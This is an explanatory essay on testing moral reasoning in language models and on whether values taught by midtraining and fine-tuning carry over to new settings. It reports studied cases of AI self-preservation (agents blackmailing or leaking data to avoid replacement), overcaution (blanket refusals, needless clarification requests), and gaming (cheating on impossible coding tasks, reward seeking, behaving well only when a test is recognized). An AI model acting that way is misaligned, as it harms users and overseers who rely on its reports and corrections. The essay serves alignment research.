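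Zhu and Lazar are more convincing when they point out that nobody knows what a score of 70 means without a human comparison. The closest comparison is a check in the original study, in which two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is good evidence that the criteria don't strongly favour either side. If those scores are on the same scale as the models', the experts did worse than models that score around 70. That comparison is uncertain because the paper describes a scale from 0 to 100 but prints a formula that runs from −1 to 1, and because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria.

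### Working from a stated principle

Stating the moral principle in the prompt avoids arguments about which principle is right. *MOREBENCH* includes 150 cases that require models to reason within one of five ethical theories. Models averaged 65.9 percent with Kant's theory of duty and 64.8 percent with Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much happiness they produce. They did worse with Aristotle's ethics of character (58.0 percent) and with David Gauthier's theory that morality consists of rules self-interested people would agree to (56.7 percent). The researchers suggest that this is because the first two theories are more common in academic writing. If so, the gap resembles the one in GPT-4's scores, which were higher in bases 8 and 16 than in base 9. However, the criteria for some theories may just be harder to meet.

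Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested reasoning from premises more directly. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three ethical theories and asked models to supply either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. One argument uses an imaginary machine that would give its user endless pleasure but cut them off from reality. Its premises are that refusing the machine would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered, and that refusing it isn't irrational. Its conclusion is that pleasure can't be the only thing worth having for its own sake.

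The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. The score, known as F1, combines precision *P* (the share of a model's statements that are correct) with recall *R* (here, the share of the correct statements that the model found):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The instructions were to list all the conclusions that the premises supported, but the answer key had only one. A model that listed four conclusions, including the one in the key, would have a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 of 0.4. Models also lost points when they split one correct statement in two, because the grading model compared each half with the whole statement.

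Follow-up experiments with five models confirmed that the format had lowered the scores. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to give raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. A short explanation of what counts as an argument also helped most of the models. When Kierans and colleagues chose the best format for each model after seeing the results, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68, but choosing this way exaggerates the improvement. When every model used the same improved format, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. Much of the apparent failure came from the test, as it did with the distracting statements in arithmetic problems.

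Removing the encyclopedia text barely lowered scores on finding the conclusion and often raised them. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models were reconstructing well-known arguments from memory. They may be right, but a model could also work out the conclusion without knowing the argument, because the premises about the pleasure machine imply it. In either case, as the researchers acknowledge, the test doesn't show that a model can apply a theory to a new situation.

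An invented norm would make a better test. Suppose in some town, anyone who borrows a tool must return it with a small gift, unless the lender already owes them a favour. A tester could ask what each person owes in increasingly complicated cases. These questions have definite answers, as sums in base 9 do, and no model could have memorized them. The test would measure whether a model can follow an unfamiliar norm, but not whether it can tell a good norm from a bad one.

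### When the usual verdict is wrong

A tester can also change a familiar dilemma so that the usual verdict no longer fits. In a dilemma that psychologists have used for decades, a druggist charges $2,000 for a drug that could save a dying woman. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half of that and considers stealing it. Suppose the tester adds that the druggist has agreed to accept the rest of the money later. Heinz then has no need to steal, and a model that still weighs the woman's life against the druggist's property is repeating the old debate. As a control, the tester could change the chemical in the drug, which should not change the model's answer.

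In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar describes a related experiment that varies whether a rule deserves to be obeyed. He and his colleagues Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali built the cases from real requests on internet forums for help getting around a rule. In some cases, helping would harm nobody, and either the rule is unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or the person has good reason for an exception. In the control cases, a model would be right to refuse.

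OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok made the opposite mistake, helping with many clearly harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the cases better, though they too sometimes defended rules that didn't deserve it. Testing only one kind of request would have been misleading, because GPT would have seemed careful on the harmful ones and Grok sensible on the harmless ones.

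A model may recognize that a rule is absurd and still refuse to help someone break it because its training discourages such help, so a refusal doesn't show that the model misjudged the rule. Lazar also attributes these refusals to training rather than a lack of ability. Asking the model separately whether the rule is fair would show whether it failed to apply the concept or applied it but didn't act on it.

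### Without an answer key

All these tests face the objection that new moral cases have no agreed answers. One reply is that a tester can check whether a model's answers are consistent without deciding which are right. If adding the day of the week changes a verdict, the model has made an error, whichever verdict was better. The 2026 experiment by Kilov and colleagues is based on this idea, which they say requires neither human graders nor a model that already has the skill being tested.

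Stability alone is not enough, because a model that answered "someone might be harmed" to every case would be perfectly stable. The researchers therefore rely on earlier studies to show that models identify the right features in simple cases. Someone must also decide which changes are irrelevant, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* concedes that this is "highly subjective and contextual". Still, people may agree about many cases. Two experts checked 30 of the altered cases in the 2026 experiment and almost always agreed that the added details were irrelevant.

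A model should also change its judgement when something relevant changes. Lazar describes a test of this with 100 "ladders", each a series of seven statements that get steadily better or worse in one respect. An invented example is a charity that saves one life, then two, then five, and so on. Models compared each statement with 30 unrelated ones, 20 times each. If a model prefers saving five lives to saving two, it should choose saving five at least as often against any given alternative. The best models kept to the expected order 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a model without post-training.

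When asked directly, models put the steps of a ladder in the right order about 97 percent of the time. So they could usually identify the better option but didn't apply that ranking consistently in other comparisons. Chance may account for some of the reversals. If a model's true rates of choosing two neighbouring steps over the same alternative were 50 and 60 percent, the rates observed in 20 comparisons of each would be in the wrong order about a fifth of the time.

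Testers can also use expert panels, because philosophers who disagree about what to do can still agree on what a good answer should consider, as the similar scores for opposite conclusions in *MOREBENCH* suggest. Lazar's standard is that an answer should be well reasoned and fall within the range of views that a morally diverse society can accept. This allows for disagreement but makes the test more lenient. A model could give a reasonable answer to every case without applying the same idea of fairness throughout, so testers would still need to compare its answers with each other.

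Lazar defends holding models to a higher standard of consistency than people, arguing that laws, institutions and other people's reactions keep human inconsistency in check, and that human limits needn't set the goal for AI. These are good reasons to want consistent models, especially if they will make decisions for many people, but weaker reasons to conclude that an inconsistent model lacks a moral concept, since people who understand fairness also apply it unevenly. Lazar gives no human scores for the ladders, so it isn't clear whether 70 to 80 percent is worse than most people would score.

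## Training a value in one domain and testing it in another

A model can judge moral cases well without acting on its judgements. Researchers can test whether a value guides a model's actions by teaching the value in one kind of situation and then observing the model in a very different one. Several teams did this in 2026, and their results conflict.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Developers often teach a model spec by fine-tuning a model on conversations in which an assistant follows it. These conversations are usually consistent with more than one value, just as CoinRun's training levels, which always had the coin at the end, were consistent with both getting the coin and reaching the end. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train the model before fine-tuning on invented documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

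The researchers first tried this with cheese, writing two specs with the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to support for America. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

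When the team asked about other subjects, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both models had the same fine-tuning, so the documents must have caused the difference. The cheese conversations mattered too, because models given only the documents and some general chat training showed the values less strongly.

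The pro-America documents released with *Model Spec Midtraining* suggest how much the second model had to generalize. The 6,400 documents take forms such as product reviews, podcast transcripts and internal reports, and the published samples are all about cheese. But the documents also state the principle behind the preferences, and 1,400 of them come under the heading "Core Nationalistic Philosophy". The model therefore had to apply a stated principle to new subjects, not infer patriotism from a preference for cream cheese. This is more like using the rule for base 9 than inferring that rule from solved sums.

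Nor is there a fact about how far the principle should reach. Someone could buy American cheese out of patriotism and still oppose tariffs.

### Agents that learn they may be replaced

In a more realistic test, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from the emails that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. For this test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation was a single question and answer, with no email or tools.

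These are the average rates of harmful behavior, in percent, for two models from Alibaba:

| Model | No extra training | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

The values carried over from talking to acting, which is what a test of the third claim about values should measure. But the subject hardly changed, since the spec and the test both cover how an AI should face its own termination. A model that learned to accept replacement might still hide a failed experiment, for example.

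Enough fine-tuning may also make the documents unnecessary. The team varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a given result, though this comparison doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents. But with the largest numbers of conversations, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. Both versions' results were then close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference.

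The two experiments also used the documents at different stages of training, as a team member explained in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*. In the cheese experiment, training on the documents came before any chat training, when the model had not yet learned to answer as Llama. In the replacement tests, it came after chat training, because the team wanted to know if the method works on models already in use. One commenter worried that a model with an established identity might just behave as the documents seem intended to make it behave, without adopting the values in them. A low rate of harm in these tests is consistent with that explanation and with the model having adopted the values.

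Li and colleagues also compared three specs based on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added many subrules, and one added the reasons for each rule. The last two were equally long. Both additions reduced harmful behavior overall, but they differed in how well they prevented what the team calls policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. The rates are in percent:

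| Model | Rules only | Subrules added | Reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6 | 2 | 0 |

A model that has learned why a rule exists may be less able to distort its meaning. Some of the improvement could also come from less repetition, since a short list of rules gives the writer of the documents less to say, and the documents based on it were probably more repetitive. But repetition can't easily explain why reasons worked better than subrules of the same total length.

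### Near copies of the test

In 2025, Anthropic published a set of fictional dilemmas in which models from several companies sometimes did serious harm, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop Claude from doing this. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before the dilemmas came out.

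The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on near copies of the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI didn't take the unethical option. Training on these lowered Sonnet 4's rate of harmful behavior only from 22 to 15 percent.

The team then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to work openly and within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. As in the earlier transcripts, the AI declined to do harm, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. Training on the best set lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much text. An AI that ignores a temptation without explaining why might be following one of many rules, including "stick to the assigned task",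 and an explanation rules many of them out.

Sonnet 4 did about as well on the dilemmas after training on a much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens as it had after 85 million tokens of near copies. In the smaller dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

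The change of setting doesn't explain this improvement. When the team skipped the last step in making the dataset, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than before training. The dataset was also closer to the test than it looks. The team made it by describing the failure they were worried about and asking for principles relevant to it. The users in the conversations can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, as the AI can in the test. So the model applied what it learned from advising users to its own actions, but the moral problem was much the same in both.

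The team also ran automated audits that cover a wider range of misbehavior. Training on the near copies did not reduce misbehavior in these audits, while training on the advice dataset produced the best overall score. This is good evidence that a low score on the original dilemmas can be misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near copies. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways.

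### Reciting the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large, well-made set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the constitution doesn't mention the blackmail tests.

To check whether models were only reciting such documents, the team compared many experimental models and found that those with better recall of the constitution also answered open questions better and blackmailed less. They conclude that the models had internalized some of the content. The lower blackmail rate supports this more directly than the correlation between recall and answer quality, because training on more documents could improve recall and answers for separate reasons. The team also reports that later reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the answers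 to open questions.

Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. In a related test, Sonnet 4 did harm more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Part of what the models learned may be a description of a character called Claude, which they don't always apply to themselves.

### When the effect fades

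OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a largely negative result. "Alignment" here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The team took a model the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that stories about AI can influence how a model behaves. In one story, an AI monitor called Astra has to choose between deception and truth.

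All three copies then went through training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, without any safety training. The team tested them in three kinds of setting:

- On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies came out in the expected order, with the one trained on good AIs first.
- In seven chat tests, the two copies with extra documents mostly did about equally well, and no worse than the third.
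- In tests with tools and coding tasks, the three averages did not differ significantly.

In one of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better than the copy trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent, however the AIs in them behave. This effect could also explain some of Claude's improvement in *Teaching Claude Why*, because its baselines had no such documents. A control set about badly behaved AIs would show how much of the improvement came from the documents' content. The cheese experiment already has this kind of control, because both models were trained on documents about values and only the values differed.

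In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what later training can undo. Their models assign trading ships' crews to routes in an invented world. The right crew can be the cheapest one or the one that comes first under a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest jobs this year. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow the charter, and another describes dispatchers who maximize profit.

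The team then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice, and tested it on assignments in which they conflict. With GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, the outcome depended on the documents. The charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit model chose profit 92 percent of the time. But when 164 of the training examples (2 percent) favored the opposite motive, those figures fell to 13 and 46 percent.

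It was reasonable for the models to shift toward the new motive on the basis of 2 percent of the examples. The other 98 percent fit both motives, so they weren't evidence for either, and every example that did distinguish between the motives favored the new one. The CoinRun experiments found the same effect, but there it was helpful, because moving the coin in 2 percent of the levels was enough to greatly reduce the agent's mistake. The models' shift is still a warning to developers, because a small flaw in later training could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents.

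The change would not have been noticeable in conversation. The charter model with 2 percent conflicting examples still recalled the charter and still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit, about as often as the model without those examples. In another experiment, a model that reasoned in writing before each choice sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew.

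Baines and colleagues also taught all seven clauses of the charter through documents but left two out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when trained without the documents. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The improvement shrank when the documents only described the two clauses, without showing anyone applying them. In a similar experiment with an invented "Python 4", which ends every line with two semicolons, fine-tuning on some of its rules made models less likely to follow the others.

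These experiments mostly used one training run per condition, and picking crews is very different from being honest. But each choice reveals the motive behind it, which answers to moral dilemmas rarely do.

### From health advice to honest code

In a second OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a different method, rewarding good behavior directly. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and wrote realistic conversations that put those traits under pressure. In one, the user asks the model whether a turmeric study it cited earlier is real, and a good answer is to admit that it can't verify this. These conversations made up 5 percent of the model's reinforcement learning. A baseline model had the same amount of training, all on ordinary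 tasks.

The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training data, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

In another version, all the special conversations were about health. This is close to the last change listed at the start, where honesty with a customer has to carry over to honesty about an experiment. The health-trained model improved on 17 of 19 tests, most of them unrelated to medicine. On impossible coding problems, where a program can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was also less deceptive in its reasoning. Its improvement on a test of general misbehavior, from 0.840 to 0.877, could easily be due to chance.

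In one of several checks on other explanations, the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. The model showed no significant improvement on any of ten tests. Because it scored about the same as the baseline, it's also unlikely that the other models looked good only because of an unlucky baseline run. The error bars couldn't rule that out, since they reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs.

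Some of the change comes from the trained model refusing more often. On the alignment tests, it refused 23.9 percent of requests, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. When the team counted only questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The model may also have become better at noticing tests, which is harder to rule out. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations, and the trained model improved on 14 of them. But the average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, compared with an implied average of about 11.5 on the other 37. The real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or the model may have behaved best when it recognized a test.

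The researchers also concede that tests of deception, cheating and truthfulness may all depend on a common tendency towards honesty, so the tests may be closer to the training than their subjects suggest. This is hardly a problem for a concept extension probe, which is meant to detect a value that applies to both turmeric and code.

### Gemini and the question "What is 1+1?"

The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried the methods from Li and colleagues and from Kutasov and colleagues on Gemini 3 Flash, a model from a different company than the ones in those studies. They wrote a list of desirable traits, trained the model on documents that describe Gemini as having them, and fine-tuned it on single exchanges in which it gives difficult advice. They deliberately made the tests different from these exchanges. In one test, another model played a therapy client with delusions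 and tried to get Gemini to endorse them. In another, an auditor had five turns to make Gemini violate a particular trait and could adapt its approach after each reply.

The fine-tuning helped on every test, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. The documents helped on most tests, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning, but only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's other abilities. The early versions learned to list the traits when asked for important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

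The team also found that a model can apply a value too broadly. To teach "appropriate agency", they wrote examples in which the model asks for clarification of a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" The examples had included too few clear requests to show the model when not to ask. Most of the tests in this section check whether a model applies a value in new situations where it should, so they would not detect a model that also applies it where it shouldn't.

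### Comparing the studies

The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison settles why some succeeded. The table lists the differences that seem most important.

| Study | What taught the value | Other or later training | Effect in distant settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Documents about a spec, then matching conversations | None | Much less harm by email agents |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents, stories and advice | Reinforcement learning that rewards harmless behavior | Improvement lasted |
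| OpenAI | Documents about fictional AIs | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | No consistent effect |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents about a charter or profit | A few examples of the opposite motive | Original motive weakened or reversed |
| Google DeepMind | Documents about traits, then matching conversations | Ordinary conversations mixed in | Improvement on most tests |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Rewards for good traits | Ordinary tasks at the same time | Improvement on 44 of 53 tests |

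Later training is the most plausible explanation for the conflict. The documents had lasting effects where other training supported the same values, and weak effects where it supported different ones or had nothing to do with values. This suggests that midtraining shapes how a model interprets later training more than it replaces that training. In the cheese experiment, for example, the documents and conversations worked better together than either did alone.

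The documents also differed. The ones OpenAI used tell stories about other AIs, while most of the others describe the model's own character and the reasons for it. OpenAI says it did not try documents about a model's own spec. Training models on each kind of document, then giving them the same later training, would show which difference matters more.

### Harmful lessons spread too

Training on narrow misbehavior can also have broad effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in areas unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice, its scores fell by 0.36 on a general test of misbehavior and by 0.46 on questions about its goals and behavior, though neither concerned health.

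A model already trained in good traits lost only 0.08 and 0.07 on the same tests. That training may not explain the whole difference, because the first model had no reinforcement learning, and ordinary reinforcement learning might also offer some protection.

Examples of insecure code are consistent with several lessons, as are examples of a preference for cream cheese. A model trained on insecure code could learn to write bad code, or to behave like the kind of assistant that doesn't care what happens to its users. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found patterns inside models that correspond to toxic characters. Strengthening those patterns increased misbehavior across many tasks. If training often works by selecting a character, honesty about turmeric could spread to code by the same mechanism. Broad transfer alone would therefore not show that the training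 was good.

### Does variety help?

Kutasov and colleagues recommend varied training. In one experiment, they added tool definitions and more complicated instructions to training tasks built around harmful requests, leaving the requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful, the model's scores on the dilemmas improved faster than with the plain tasks. They describe the effect as substantial in their introduction but as "small but significant" in their results section.

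Variety may also carry a risk. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and produces it, whether or not that is good behavior. The paper uses a mathematical toy model to study when reinforcement learning favors reward seeking over behavior that earns reward without aiming for it.

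An example shows why this could happen. Suppose a model has 1,000 rounds of training. If they all involve the same task, a habit that suits only that task has 1,000 chances to grow stronger. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such habit has only ten chances, but the strategy of finding out what the grader wants still has 1,000.

In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it takes over. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward seeking can be offset by multiplying the variety by about the same factor. The model's existing behavior also affects the outcome. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, which is a reason to teach good values before reinforcement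 learning begins.

The prediction is consistent with the finding that variety helps. Honesty also works in many environments if the graders reward it in all of them, so variety should strengthen both honesty and reward seeking. The two lead to different behavior only where a dishonest answer would get more reward. Useful variety therefore includes tasks where cheating would succeed if the grader didn't catch and penalize it. Adding unused tools to tasks makes them look different but doesn't separate the two strategies.

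The impossible coding problems are one case where the strategies lead to different behavior, because a model can pass only by cheating. The health-trained model cheated less than the baseline, which is evidence against the idea that its training had only made it seek reward more. But a score of 0.400 still means a lot of cheating, and a model might avoid cheating only because it suspected a trap.

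### What the tests can't reach

Even if a model does no harm in *N* independent scenarios, its true rate of harm could be as high as about 3/*N*, with 95 percent confidence (from solving (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05 for *p*). After 1,000 scenarios without harm, the rate could still be 0.3 percent. A model that faced such situations a million times a day could then do harm 3,000 times a day.

That limit also assumes that future situations resemble the tested ones. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of zero on their dilemmas doesn't guarantee how it will behave in others. A model that is honest only when someone might check will give the same answers as one that is always honest, until a test offers a believable chance to lie unnoticed. Such a test is hard to build, especially for models that can recognize the usual scenarios.

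A test can also become less informative without anyone training on it. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and kept those that lowered the blackmail rate. Even if no dataset contained the test, this selection favors training that happens to suit the test. Chollet's argument about skill applies here too, since the developers did part of the adapting. The automated audits were a partial remedy because they covered other kinds of misbehavior. A stronger remedy would be for an outside group to write a new kind of situation after training ends and use it only once.
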